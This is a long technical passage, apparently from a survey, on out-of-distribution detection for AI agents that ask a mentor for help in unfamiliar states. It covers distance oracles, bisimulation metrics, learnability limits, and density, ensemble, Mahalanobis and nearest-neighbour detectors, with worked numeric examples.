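For a fixed distribution both terms grow more slowly than $T$, but again the bound is useful only in very long runs. With $n = 1$ and a million steps, the factor $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^2$ in the first term is about 1.9 million, while an agent that always abstained could lose at most one million. Ignoring constants, the bound is lower than the maximum loss from always abstaining only in runs of about 25 million steps or more.

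In this algorithm, a fixed error in the distance from the origin moves the edge of the ball only slightly, and matters less as the ball grows. The agent with a mentor needs only distances, but Liaw and Plaut's agent also needs the inputs' coordinates so that it can sort them into cubes. It must also know $L$ and the noise level.

Abstaining can keep an agent safe without a supervisor, but it doesn't give the agent the information a supervisor would. In the two worlds with every input at distance $T$, the agent would learn which world it was in from one answer by a reliable mentor.

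## Why the exact distance is out of reach for a learned agent

A computer can calculate the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers exactly and almost instantly. But the proofs require the distance in an encoding where local generalization holds. A real agent has only the numbers its sensors and programmers supply, or an encoding learned by a neural network, called *features*, which engineers usually read from one of the network's inner layers. Neither guarantees that close states call for similar actions.

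### Changing the units changes which states are familiar

In the earlier example, the agent had stored (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2). It acted at (0.3, 0.1) because the nearest stored state was 0.32 away, within the threshold of 0.5. If the second number is a length and the designer records it in centimetres instead of metres, the present state becomes (0.3, 10). The nearest stored state is now 10.0 away, so the agent asks for help although nothing in the world has changed. The opposite change of units makes the agent miss unfamiliar states. In the original units, (0.3, 30) is 28 from the nearest stored state, but dividing every second number by 100 reduces that distance to 0.41, and the agent acts.

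Calculating the threshold from the data doesn't solve this problem. With Chernova and Veloso's formula, which depends on the spacing of the stored states, the threshold rises from 4 to 202 when the units change. In the original units, the agent would ask for help at (4,3). In the new units, the same state is (4,300), and its distance to its nearest neighbour is about 100, which is below the threshold, so the agent would act.

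Engineers often divide each number by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of units, but it also gives typical changes in every number equal weight. For the coffee robot, a typical change in the kitchen's brightness would count as much as a typical change in the gap between its arm and the vase.

Changing the units can't solve the problem in the X-ray example, where the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm. Units that put 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart put 2 mm and 2.1 mm equally far apart, so the agent would also ask about harmless differences at other sizes. The encoding has to enlarge differences only around 3 mm, so its designer has to know that the jump is there.

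Plaut and colleagues reply that the oracle only has to detect unfamiliar states, which is more tractable than constructing a full encoding. This is partly right, since a yes-or-no answer at each step contains far less information than a full set of coordinates. But the answer still depends on the encoding, so assuming an oracle can mean assuming a great deal of knowledge, as an extreme case shows.

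Every task has an encoding that satisfies local generalization. One such encoding represents each state only by the mentor's action there, with 0 for "left" and $1/L$ for "right". If the mentor takes the same action in two states, using one state's action in the other causes no loss. If the actions differ, the states are $1/L$ apart and the assumption allows a loss of up to $L \cdot 1/L = 1$, the largest possible. But when the agent proposes to go right, the oracle returns a distance of 0 to the stored "right" states if the mentor would go right in the current state, and $1/L$ if not. This distance reveals the mentor's action, so an agent with access to the oracle would hardly need a mentor.

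At the opposite extreme, raw sensor readings make the distance trivial to compute, but local generalization may fail. Useful encodings lie between the two. The reply therefore reduces how much the agent must be able to compute, but a person or training process still has to work out which differences between states affect the outcome.

### A distance defined by consequences

It is possible to write that knowledge into the distance. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup did so in 2004 with the *bisimulation metric*, which treats two states as close if every action has similar consequences in both:

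$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Bigl[\, c_R\,\bigl|r(s,a)-r(s',a)\bigr| \;+\; c_T\,W_d\bigl(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s',a)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state, and $c_R$ and $c_T$ are positive weights that sum to at most 1. $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the first distribution into the second. The unknown $d$ appears on both sides, so the usual method starts with $d=0$ everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $c_T$.

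Suppose two kitchens differ only in whether a vase stands in the path of the robot's arm. Sweeping the arm across the counter earns nothing at that step in either kitchen. Afterwards the robot earns 1 per step forever if the counter is intact and 0 forever if the vase is broken. With $c_R = 0.1$ and $c_T = 0.9$, the distance $d$ between "intact" and "broken" satisfies $d = 0.1 + 0.9d$, so $d = 1$, the maximum. The distance between the two kitchens is then $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, even though the vase may occupy only a few pixels of the camera image.

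This distance would give the agent much of what the proofs require. Plaut and colleagues show that, if the mentor is optimal, local generalization follows from the more familiar condition of Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast payoffs change with distance. The bisimulation metric provides such a limit. If future rewards lose 10% of their weight per step, any action's long-run value differs by at most $d/c_R$ between two states at distance $d$. Copying an optimal mentor's action from one state to the other then loses at most $2d/c_R$, because the comparison involves two actions. At a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2, on a scale where the long-run value can reach 10.

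The agent can't calculate the exact distance because the formula contains rewards and transition probabilities that it is still learning. In Plaut and colleagues' setting, it never observes rewards. A robot that has never seen a vase break may therefore mistake the dangerous kitchen for a familiar one. If it predicts that sweeping is harmless in both kitchens, it will calculate a distance of 0. If it gives breakage a 10% chance, it will calculate 0.09, a tenth of the true value.

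A neural network can learn to approximate such a metric from recorded transitions, but a new state has no recorded transitions to learn from. The approximation is therefore least reliable in the states the detector is supposed to catch. More data about familiar kitchens will not necessarily fix this, because the network still lacks information about the unfamiliar one.

### Distances concentrate in high dimensions

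Even with sensible units, distances can become less informative when each point is a long list of numbers. Beyer and colleagues proved in 1999 that if the spread of the distances becomes negligible relative to their average as the number of dimensions grows, the nearest and farthest stored points end up almost equally far from the new point.

Points drawn uniformly from a unit cube meet this condition. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, with a variance of 7/180. The distance between two points in $n$ dimensions is the square root of the sum of $n$ such squared differences, so it is typically about $\sqrt{n/6}$, while its standard deviation stays near 0.24 whatever $n$ is. In two dimensions the average distance is about 0.52, so the standard deviation is nearly half the average. In 3,000 dimensions, roughly the size of a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels,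 the average is 22.4 and the standard deviation is about 1% of it.

With 10,000 stored points in that space, the nearest would be about 21.5 away and the farthest about 23.2. If a vase appears and pushes 30 of the 3,000 numbers to their maximum, the typical distance to a stored point rises by only 0.11, less than half a standard deviation, so a detector based on overall distance would have difficulty detecting the vase.

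The proofs still hold when distances concentrate, because an exact oracle would still return the right distance. But their threshold for a million steps would be about 1 here, so the agent would ask for help every time. Concentration also makes measurement errors matter more, because a 1% error is 0.22, about as much as the distances themselves vary.

Uniform noise is close to the worst case, though. Camera images are highly regular, and if ten quantities, such as the positions of the arm and the lamp, determine all 3,000 numbers, distances can behave much as they would in ten dimensions. Nearest neighbours also remain informative when the data form tight clusters and the present state falls inside one, as with a robot that repeats the same movement every day. Concentration is therefore a stronger reason to look for a compact encoding than to reject distance itself.

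### Learning a detector from familiar states alone

An agent could learn directly to separate familiar from unfamiliar states, without computing the distance. Its training examples would all be familiar states, because nobody can collect examples of every unfamiliar one in advance. The question is whether any algorithm can guarantee that its error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows.

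*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proves that no algorithm can learn out-of-distribution detection if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions may be anything. The proof requires only that the detector has at least two different rules to choose from. This is because the distributions can overlap, and when a state occurs under both, the better decision depends on how often unfamiliar states turn up. Accepting the state is right when they make up 10% of cases and wrong when they make up 90%, but the training examples look the same either way.

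Out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar states don't overlap. Fang and colleagues' second theorem shows this for detectors whose class of rules has a finite VC dimension, provided that each possible state is rejected by at least one rule and there is no finite limit on how many states a rule can accept. Ordinary neural networks with continuous inputs generally meet these conditions. A similar theorem holds for AUROC, so the problem remains even if no threshold is chosen.

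Given smooth inputs, a finite VC dimension was enough for Plaut and colleagues' agent to learn the mentor's policy. Learning a detector is different because the detector sees examples of only one of its two answers, while a policy learner sees examples of both "left" and "right".

For fully connected networks and distributions that don't overlap, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. On a finite set, a learner can accept the inputs it has already seen, and eventually it will have seen all the common ones. This helps little when the set is very large. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour channel, and Plaut and colleagues argue that a real agent will likely never see exactly the same state twice.

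Fang and colleagues also describe a more practical condition under which detection can be learned, which they call *compatibility*. For each familiar distribution, a single rule must be nearly optimal both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds. They conclude that detection can work for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training images.

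Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirements further by letting the detector use any rule. They also consider learners whose need for data depends on the distribution and has no limit fixed in advance. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar states is not enough to make detection learnable. After any finite number of examples, a state the learner has not seen might come from the familiar distribution or be one it must reject. If a share $\alpha$ of later states is unfamiliar, no learner can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every pair of distributions. When $\alpha$ is 10%, that limit is 9%, while a detector that accepted every state would have an error of 10%.

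Their positive results need some further structure.

| What the learner may assume | Learnable if the data needed can vary with the distribution? | Learnable from an amount of data fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known $\tau$ | Yes | Yes, if the width of the familiar region has a known limit |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how sharply one of the two densities changes | Yes | Yes, with the same limit on width |
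| No overlap, and a convex familiar region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Convexity alone is not enough, because nearly all familiar states may lie on the edge of a disc. A learner that accepts the polygon spanned by its examples covers the inside of the disc but almost none of the edge.

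The case with a gap matters most here because Garov and Chaudhuri's learner then follows the plain ask-or-act rule with threshold $\tau$, accepting every state within $\tau$ of a stored example. It never misses an unfamiliar state, and its false alarms become rarer with more data, but the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, like the query limit in the proofs. The designer must also know $\tau$ and measure it in an encoding where the gap exists. On a motorway, the distance to the next car shrinks smoothly from comfortable to alarming, so it isn't obvious where a gap between familiar and unfamiliar states would come from.

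The theorems rule out a general-purpose substitute for the oracle that is learned from familiar states without further assumptions. They don't contradict the guarantees for an agent that has the oracle, because those proofs never require the agent to identify which distribution a state came from. Such an agent may safely act in a state from a new distribution if the mentor took the proposed action in a nearby state.

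### Knowing the familiar distribution perfectly

A detector can fail even when the familiar distribution is known exactly, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain its failures. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that for any score computed from one input at a time, there is some different distribution on which the detector does no better than chance. The theorem requires that inputs with the same score still vary, which is normal when a single number summarises many.

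Nearest-neighbour distance is such a score. Suppose familiar states are spread evenly around a circle of radius 0.4 centred on one stored state. A new distribution that always produces the same point on the circle gets identical scores, so the detector cannot distinguish the two distributions. Under local generalization this is harmless, because the loss is at most $0.4L$ anywhere on the circle. Without local generalization, the loss at that point could exceed this bound, for example if it is where the robot's utensil touches a person's mouth.

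The theorem no longer applies once the designer specifies which unfamiliar distributions matter. If these never overlap with the familiar one, a perfect model of the familiar *density* (probability per unit of volume) completely separates familiar states from unfamiliar ones, because it assigns zero density to every unfamiliar state. Zhang and colleagues show that if the distributions do overlap, every detector makes some errors, and a wrong model can outperform the true one.

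Learned density models can assign higher densities to unfamiliar inputs than to their training data. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, for example, do this with pictures of house numbers. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) attributes this to a property of high-dimensional distributions, whose samples can fall almost entirely outside the densest region. A standard normal distribution in 3,000 dimensions is densest at its centre, yet nearly all its samples lie about 55 units away. The paper therefore proposes checking whether an input lies in the *typical set*, where the samples fall, instead of relying on high density alone.

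Zhang and colleagues disagree, because nobody would expect even an infinite sample of animal and vehicle images to include a house number. The true density of house numbers should be zero, so they attribute the high density to errors in the learned model. Their explanation seems the better one for these datasets. Under either account, a high density from a learned model doesn't show that a state is familiar to the agent.

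Greater accuracy also cannot stop density from depending on how the data is encoded. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) examine this dependence in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, using encodings that lose no information. For example, suppose a state $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. The density is 0.2 at $x = 0.1$ and 1.8 at $x = 0.9$, so the first state looks more unusual. Recording $x^2$ instead makes the density 1 everywhere. Recording $x^4$ makes it 50 for the first state and about 0.6 for the second, which reverses the order. Each encoding can be converted back into the others, and the density model is exact in all three.

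Le Lan and Dinh argue that a method for finding anomalies should not depend on the choice of encoding. According to appliedAI TransferLab, conference reviewers rejected an earlier submission mainly because they did not accept this premise. An engineer who chose an encoding for good reasons may want the result to depend on it, and straight-line distance depends on the encoding too. Density's dependence on the encoding is still a problem for anyone who hopes that a density can reveal unfamiliarity without someone first deciding which differences matter. One solution is to divide the familiar density by a second, reference density, since re-encoding changes both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. The designer then has to choose the reference, which amounts to saying what kind of unfamiliar state to expect.

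### Different situations with the same observation

An exact distance doesn't help if the sensors miss something the right action depends on. In Chernova and Veloso's driving task, for example, fog doesn't change the state. Suppose a mentor stays in lane on a clear afternoon but moves right in fog. The agent has stored the four numbers that made up the afternoon's state with the action "stay". When the same numbers come up in fog and the agent proposes to stay, the nearest-neighbour distance is exactly 0, so the agent stays in lane without asking for help.

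The oracle has made no error here. Local generalization has failed, because it allows no loss at a distance of 0, whatever the value of $L$. Plaut and colleagues exclude such cases from their proofs by assuming that the agent observes everything relevant, and they list this assumption among the limitations of their work.

The agent's random training queries might eventually expose the conflict, since the mentor would give different answers for the same state. But the default learner's guarantee applies only if the mentor follows a fixed policy on the states the agent sees, and no such policy fits both answers.

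Keeping a history can help. If the fog came in gradually and other cars slowed down, the last ten observations might distinguish the two situations when the latest one cannot. The state would then have 40 numbers instead of four, and for a million steps the bound on the query rate would rise from about 25% to 84%. History doesn't help with a fact that never affects what the sensors record, such as whether the vase is a cheap copy or an heirloom. An extra sensor may work better if the designer knows what it should detect. Even with good sensors, a neural network that learns the encoding can still map different inputs to the same features.

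## What the survey of detection methods offers an agent

No detector can learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar state, but engineers have built many that recognise some. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2024) is the survey that researchers usually cite for these methods. Most of the methods come from work on image classifiers.

### Five tasks and two kinds of change

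Yang and colleagues bring together five research areas that had developed in isolation under different names.

| Task | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Flags departures from a defined normal | Faulty parts on an assembly line |
| Novelty detection | Flags new classes, often to learn from them | A handwritten digit missing from the training set |
| Open-set recognition | Sorts inputs into known classes and rejects the rest | Recognising six digits and rejecting the other four |
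| OOD detection | Does the same job, but usually with a second dataset as the unfamiliar one | Sorting animals and vehicles, and rejecting house numbers |
| Outlier detection | Picks odd items out of a collection it can see in full | Cleaning a dataset |

An agent that asks for help faces a problem closest to open-set recognition and OOD detection, because it has to choose among known actions and also notice when it shouldn't choose.

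The survey also distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but the possible labels stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives a sketch of one. In a *semantic shift*, an input belongs to a class absent from the training data. Yang and colleagues concentrate on semantic shift because a good classifier should still recognise the sketched dog.

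This distinction works badly for an agent. If the label is the mentor's action, a vase on the coffee robot's counter adds no new label. The robot can still move its arm left, move it right or stop, and the vase only changes which action is correct. The survey's main definition would class this as a covariate shift, which a robot is supposed to handle without help, but here the robot should ask. If the designer instead used the objects in view as labels, the vase would be a new class, but the robot would also ask about a harmless new teapot and would miss a familiar vase in a dangerous new place.

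Yang and colleagues make an exception for game-playing agents and other models that weren't designed to transfer to new settings. For these models, any change in the inputs counts as out-of-distribution, so the robot would ask about a green countertop as well as the vase. They also offer a broader definition, under which a detector should flag inputs to which the model cannot or should not generalise. This definition suits an agent better, but it doesn't specify what to compute.

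### Scores from the policy's outputs

A classifier's last layer produces a raw number for each possible output, called a *logit*. A policy that chooses from a short list of actions can work the same way. The softmax function turns the logits $z_a$ into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities. Yang and colleagues trace OOD detection research back to this simple baseline. The *maximum logit* is the largest $z_a$. The *energy* is $-\ln\sum_b e^{z_b}$, and an input with low energy counts as familiar.

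Suppose a motorway policy produces these invented logits for staying in lane, moving left and moving right.

| State | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one right action | 7, 4, 3 | 0.94 | 7 | −7.07 |
| Familiar, two acceptable actions | 7, 7, 3 | 0.50 | 7 | −7.70 |
| Unfamiliar | 1, −2, −3 | 0.94 | 1 | −1.07 |

An agent that asked for help whenever the MSP fell below 0.8 would wrongly ask in the second state, where either action is fine, and wrongly act in the third, which is unfamiliar. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same in the first and third states. The maximum logit and the energy also depend on the overall size of the logits, so they separate the third state from the other two.

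Unfamiliar states don't always produce small logits. Yang and colleagues trace some overconfidence to the way many networks rescale their internal signals with averages from the training data. On unfamiliar images, this can produce abnormally strong signals and outputs. A method called ReAct caps the strongest signals before computing the score.

These scores take little extra compute because the policy has already computed the logits, and they don't require retraining or a memory of past states. But a robot policy that directly outputs a joint angle has no list of probabilities to compute them from.

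Another approach, *outlier exposure*, trains the classifier on examples of unfamiliar inputs so that it learns to spread its probability evenly over the labels for such inputs. Yang and colleagues report that this can work much better, but that the results depend heavily on how closely the examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs it later receives. They also describe a variant that learns from the unlabelled data a system collects in use. An agent would collect plenty of this data, but it would have to survive its first unfamiliar states without the improved detector.

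### Density and reconstruction

Density methods estimate how probable each region of states is and flag the improbable ones. *Kernel density estimation*, for example, places a small bump of probability on every stored state and adds the bumps up. The stored states in the first example are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2). If the bumps are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.5, the one on the nearest state, (0,2), contributes 88% of the density at (4,3). Far from the data, this score therefore depends mostly on the distance to the nearest stored state.

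Yang and colleagues consider such classical estimates better suited to low-dimensional data. Neural density models can handle images, but they are hard to train and often do worse than scores from a classifier. Distance methods compare an input with the centre of each class or with stored examples.

Reconstruction methods train a network, called an *autoencoder*, to compress familiar inputs and then restore them. The score is the squared difference between the input $x$ and its restored version. It should be high for unfamiliar inputs, because the network should restore them badly. Suppose a state consists of the speeds of two cars, which in training were always equal and far below 300. The network can store their average and output it twice. For speeds of 30 and 30 the error is 0. For 30 and 10 the network returns 20 and 20, so the error is $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$. But for 300 and 300 the error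 is 0 again, even though these speeds are unfamiliar. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a framework for testing detectors on agents, also warn that a flexible autoencoder can sometimes restore unfamiliar inputs too well.

### Ensembles and one-class methods

The policy copies behind Hoque and colleagues' novelty score form an *ensemble*. Its models tend to agree where the data are plentiful and often diverge where they are scarce. Mittag and colleagues measure disagreement about the next state instead of the action:

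$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl\lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar s_{t+1}\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}$ is one model's prediction and $\bar s_{t+1}$ is the average prediction. If three models predict that a movement will leave the robot's arm 9.8, 10 and 10.2 cm from the vase, the score is about 0.03. If they predict 4, 10 and 16 cm, the score is 24.

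Yang and colleagues rate ensembles as less competitive for OOD detection. They say the same of *Monte Carlo dropout*, which approximates an ensemble with less compute by running one network several times with random parts switched off. But their field mostly tests image classifiers, and an agent may still have a good reason to prefer an ensemble like this one, which can score a movement before the robot makes it.

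One-class methods learn a boundary around the familiar data. *Deep SVDD* (deep support vector data description) trains a network $\phi$ to map familiar inputs close to a fixed centre $c$, and scores a new input by $\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2$. It needs no labels, so an agent can train it using only a record of the states it has visited. However, the network can fit the training data perfectly by mapping every input to $c$, which also gives every unfamiliar state a score of 0. The designer has to prevent this, for instance by restricting the kind of network.

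### How later surveys change the picture

Yang also co-wrote a follow-up about models that learn from images and text together, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It concentrates on CLIP, which can match an image to the best-fitting phrase in a list. CLIP's training data were so broad that checking whether an input differs from them is no longer a useful test. An input now counts as unfamiliar if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, and the detector may need few familiar images or none.

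The divisions within the field have also changed. Miyai and colleagues counted CLIP-based papers at leading venues up to June 2024 and found 13 on OOD detection, six on anomalies in appearance and none on open-set recognition, which they think has merged into OOD detection. Work on detecting new classes without classifying the known ones has slowed, partly because results on the common one-class tests have reached about 99%.

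For the coffee robot, a designer could list "clear counter" and "counter with cups", and have the robot ask for help when the camera image fits neither. The list makes it easy to see and change what counts as familiar. But if someone adds "counter with a vase", the detector will accept that scene because CLIP recognizes vases, even if no mentor has shown the robot how to reach around one.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, adopt the survey's broad view but organise the methods by stage of development and type of learning, including *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards. They use a traffic-sign detector for European cars to separate three kinds of failure. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was built for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training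 set has too few pictures of it. In the third case, the model may simply have failed to learn the sign.

Measuring distance to the training data could catch the first two but not the third, because that sign is familiar. The refined rule from the proofs has a better chance of catching the third, because in the nearby examples the mentor takes a different action from the wrong one the agent proposes.

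Two robotics works from 2026 show the limits of using OOD detection alone. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes monitors that check explicit logical rules from monitors that use looser signs of trouble. A rule such as "keep the arm 10 cm from any glass" addresses danger directly, even in a familiar state, but only if someone thought to write it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a difficulty with policies that sample each action from a learned distribution, because successive actions can differ greatly. A robot that sometimes passes a vase on the left and sometimes on the right may look uncertain when both routes are fine.

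Reinforcement learning seems to have no survey of similar breadth. Mittag and colleagues come closest with their review of earlier benchmarks. They explain that results on images don't carry over because an agent's actions, unlike a classifier's outputs, help determine what it sees next.

### Many detectors, none perfect

Plaut and colleagues cite this survey in their 2024 paper to show that many detectors exist, and in their 2025 paper to show that none is perfect. Both claims hold, because an agent can have many ways to compute a score without any of them being perfectly accurate.

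The July 2022 manuscript of the survey lists 85 papers under OOD detection, nine of them under distance methods. Nearly any of these methods could give the algorithm a score to compare with its threshold, but the regret guarantee also requires that no state far from past experience scores below the threshold. Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC and similar averages, which don't measure performance on the worst state. A detector could order 99% of pairs correctly and still give the kitchen with the vase the lowest score.

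Yang and colleagues give several reasons to distrust even the averages. Methods that did well on small images did not always do well on ImageNet, a much larger collection with many more classes. Some early tests included familiar classes among the supposedly unfamiliar images. Most earlier detectors also responded to changes in appearance rather than meaning. Given Fang and colleagues' impossibility results, "open problem" may even be too hopeful a description for a detector that has to work everywhere, though it seems about right for one used by a particular robot in a known building.

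### A score for each action

To replace the distance used in the proofs, a detector has to score the proposed action as well as the state. Few of the detectors in the survey do this, and some scores that involve the action are available too late for the agent to ask for help.

| Score | Available before acting? | Specific to the proposed action? |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit | Yes | Only for the policy's preferred action |
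| Energy | Yes | No |
| Density, reconstruction error, deep SVDD | Yes | If trained separately for each action |
| Ensemble disagreement about the next state | Yes | Yes |
| Error in predicting the next state | No | Only for the action taken |

Training a separate detector for each action divides the data. If the mentor braked hard in 10 of 1,000 demonstrations, the detector for hard braking has ten examples. That is very few for a neural network, but a nearest-neighbour distance can work with one.

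Ensemble disagreement avoids this problem because a single set of models can learn from all the actions together. But it measures whether an outcome is predictable, not whether it is good. A robot that had broken many vases would confidently predict the next breakage, so its disagreement score would be low and it would go ahead. The distance in the proofs avoids this flaw because it counts only actions the mentor chose.

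### A score over time

Some anomalies can be detected only from a sequence of observations. The survey by Yang and colleagues leaves out *contextual* anomalies, which are unusual only in their setting, and *collective* anomalies, which are unusual only as a group. For example, a stationary car is normal at a red light but alarming in the fast lane, and an agent that looks at one frame may not be able to tell which situation it is seeing.

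Mittag and colleagues give every detector a record of states, actions and rewards, and require a score for each time step. One of their detectors learns to predict the next state from the present state and action, draws many predictions from several models and takes the smallest error among them. In a car, for example, it can detect that the brakes have become weaker even when every individual state looks normal. But it can compute the error only after the car has braked, so it can't prompt the agent to ask for help until the next step.

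Another detector, the *cumulative sum*, adds up small deviations:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is a measure of error, $\nu$ is its usual average and $k$ is an allowance for noise. With $\nu = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, a lasting rise in the error from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to the sum at each step, so the sum passes a threshold of 3 on the seventh step. A single error of 3 raises the sum by only 1.5, and three normal steps bring it back to zero. The method suits slow wear in a robot's joints, although in this example the agent acts six times before it asks for help. It does not protect against a vase that appears once.

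In Mittag and colleagues' own tests on a simulated lunar lander, several detectors recognised corrupted observations accurately, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were difficult to detect.

### The price of asking and the price of a mistake

Suppose a mistake would cost $H$, a query costs $c$, and the proposed action is wrong with probability $p$. If the mentor's answer is reliable, the agent should ask whenever

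$$p\,H > c$$

One threshold on unfamiliarity can't suit both minor and serious mistakes. If a query takes one minute and a mistake means five minutes of mopping up coffee, the robot should ask when $p$ exceeds 20%. If the mistake would break an heirloom worth 10,000 minutes of someone's time, it should ask when $p$ exceeds 0.01%.

The survey is of little help with this choice. Yang and colleagues only briefly mention *learning with rejection*, the older study of classifiers that may abstain, as a related topic. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and queries as separate objectives because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other.

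Even if the agent knew the exchange rate, it would still need $p$, the probability of error, and a detector's score is not a probability. Mittag and colleagues make this point about reconstruction error and ensemble disagreement. A designer can convert scores into probabilities by counting how often the agent was wrong at each score, but checking a rate of 0.01% takes tens of thousands of comparable cases, and the agent doesn't have those for unfamiliar states.

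## Distance detectors tested on images

Distance detectors usually measure the distance between features instead of the true distance. Most detectors of this kind are added to a neural network already trained to classify images.

The designer runs the training images through the network and records each image's features, which are the numbers from the layer just before the logits, often 512 or 2,048 per image. A new image goes through the same network, and the detector measures how far its features lie from the recorded ones. The designer sets the distance threshold, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. An agent could do the same with an inner layer of its policy network, using the mentor's actions in place of class labels.

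### Distance to the centre of a class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise the training images instead of storing them. For each class $c$ they compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$. They also compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which describes how far the features spread around their class averages in each direction. For an image with features $z$, the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to class $c$ and the resulting score are

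$$M_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c), \qquad M(z) = \min_c M_c(z)$$

Suppose a class has its centre at (0,0), and its two features vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2,0) and (0,2) are the same straight-line distance from the centre, but their scores are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The second point is more unusual because the class hardly varies in that direction. Changing a feature's units doesn't change the score. But, as with dividing by the standard deviation, typical changes count equally in every direction.

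The method works best if each class's features form a single bell-shaped cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. An agent's experience may not fit this description well. If a mentor brakes both for red lights and for pedestrians, the features for "brake" may form two clusters, with their average in the empty space between them.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examine why the score often fails on images that resemble the training set. Their network learned CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten other classes. The two collections differed clearly in the 120 directions where the features varied most. In the remaining directions they looked alike, but those directions still made up much of the total distance and drowned out the difference.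 The *relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts what all classes have in common:

$$M_{\text{rel}}(z) = \min_c\,\bigl[M_c(z) - M_0(z)\bigr]$$

$M_0$ is the distance to the centre of the whole training set, using a covariance matrix computed without class labels. In this test, the change raised AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%.

An invented example shows how the subtraction works. Two equally common classes have centres at (−3,0) and (3,0), and both features have a variance of 1 within each class. Across the whole training set, the first feature then has a variance of 10 and the second has a variance of 1.

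| Features | Kind of image | $M$ | $M_0$ | $M_{\text{rel}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | Familiar, but unusually bright | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | Unfamiliar, between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 100) | Unfamiliar, blindingly bright | 10,000 | 10,000.9 | −0.9 |

The plain score puts the first two images in the wrong order, and the relative score corrects this. But the relative score rates the third image as familiar, because the second feature cancels out completely. If a mentor's actions never depended on brightness in training, a robot using this score might not ask for help when the lights fail.

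### Distance to the nearest stored examples

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) return to using stored examples and make no assumption about the shape of the classes.

1. Run each training image through the network and divide its feature vector by its length, so that every stored vector has length 1.
2. Do the same with the new image.
3. Compute the straight-line distance from the new vector to every stored one and sort the distances.
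4. Take the $k$-th smallest distance, $r_k$, as the score.
5. Treat the image as unfamiliar if $r_k$ exceeds the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

Suppose the stored features are (4,3), (3,4) and (10,0), with $k = 2$ and a threshold of 0.6. After normalisation they become (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). A new image with features (5,12) becomes (0.38, 0.92), and its distances to the stored vectors are 0.53, 0.25 and 1.11. The second smallest is 0.53, which is below the threshold, so the detector accepts the image. An image with features (−3,4) becomes (−0.6, 0.8), and its distances are 1.41, 1.20 and 1.79. The second smallest is 1.41, which is above the threshold, so an agent would ask for help.

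Sun and colleagues found that familiar images tend to produce longer feature vectors, so two of them can lie far apart just because one vector is longer. Normalising the vectors, which means dividing each by its length, lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. However, the detector can then no longer use length as evidence that an image is familiar. An image with features (0.03, 0.04), which barely activates the network, becomes identical to a stored image with features (3, 4).

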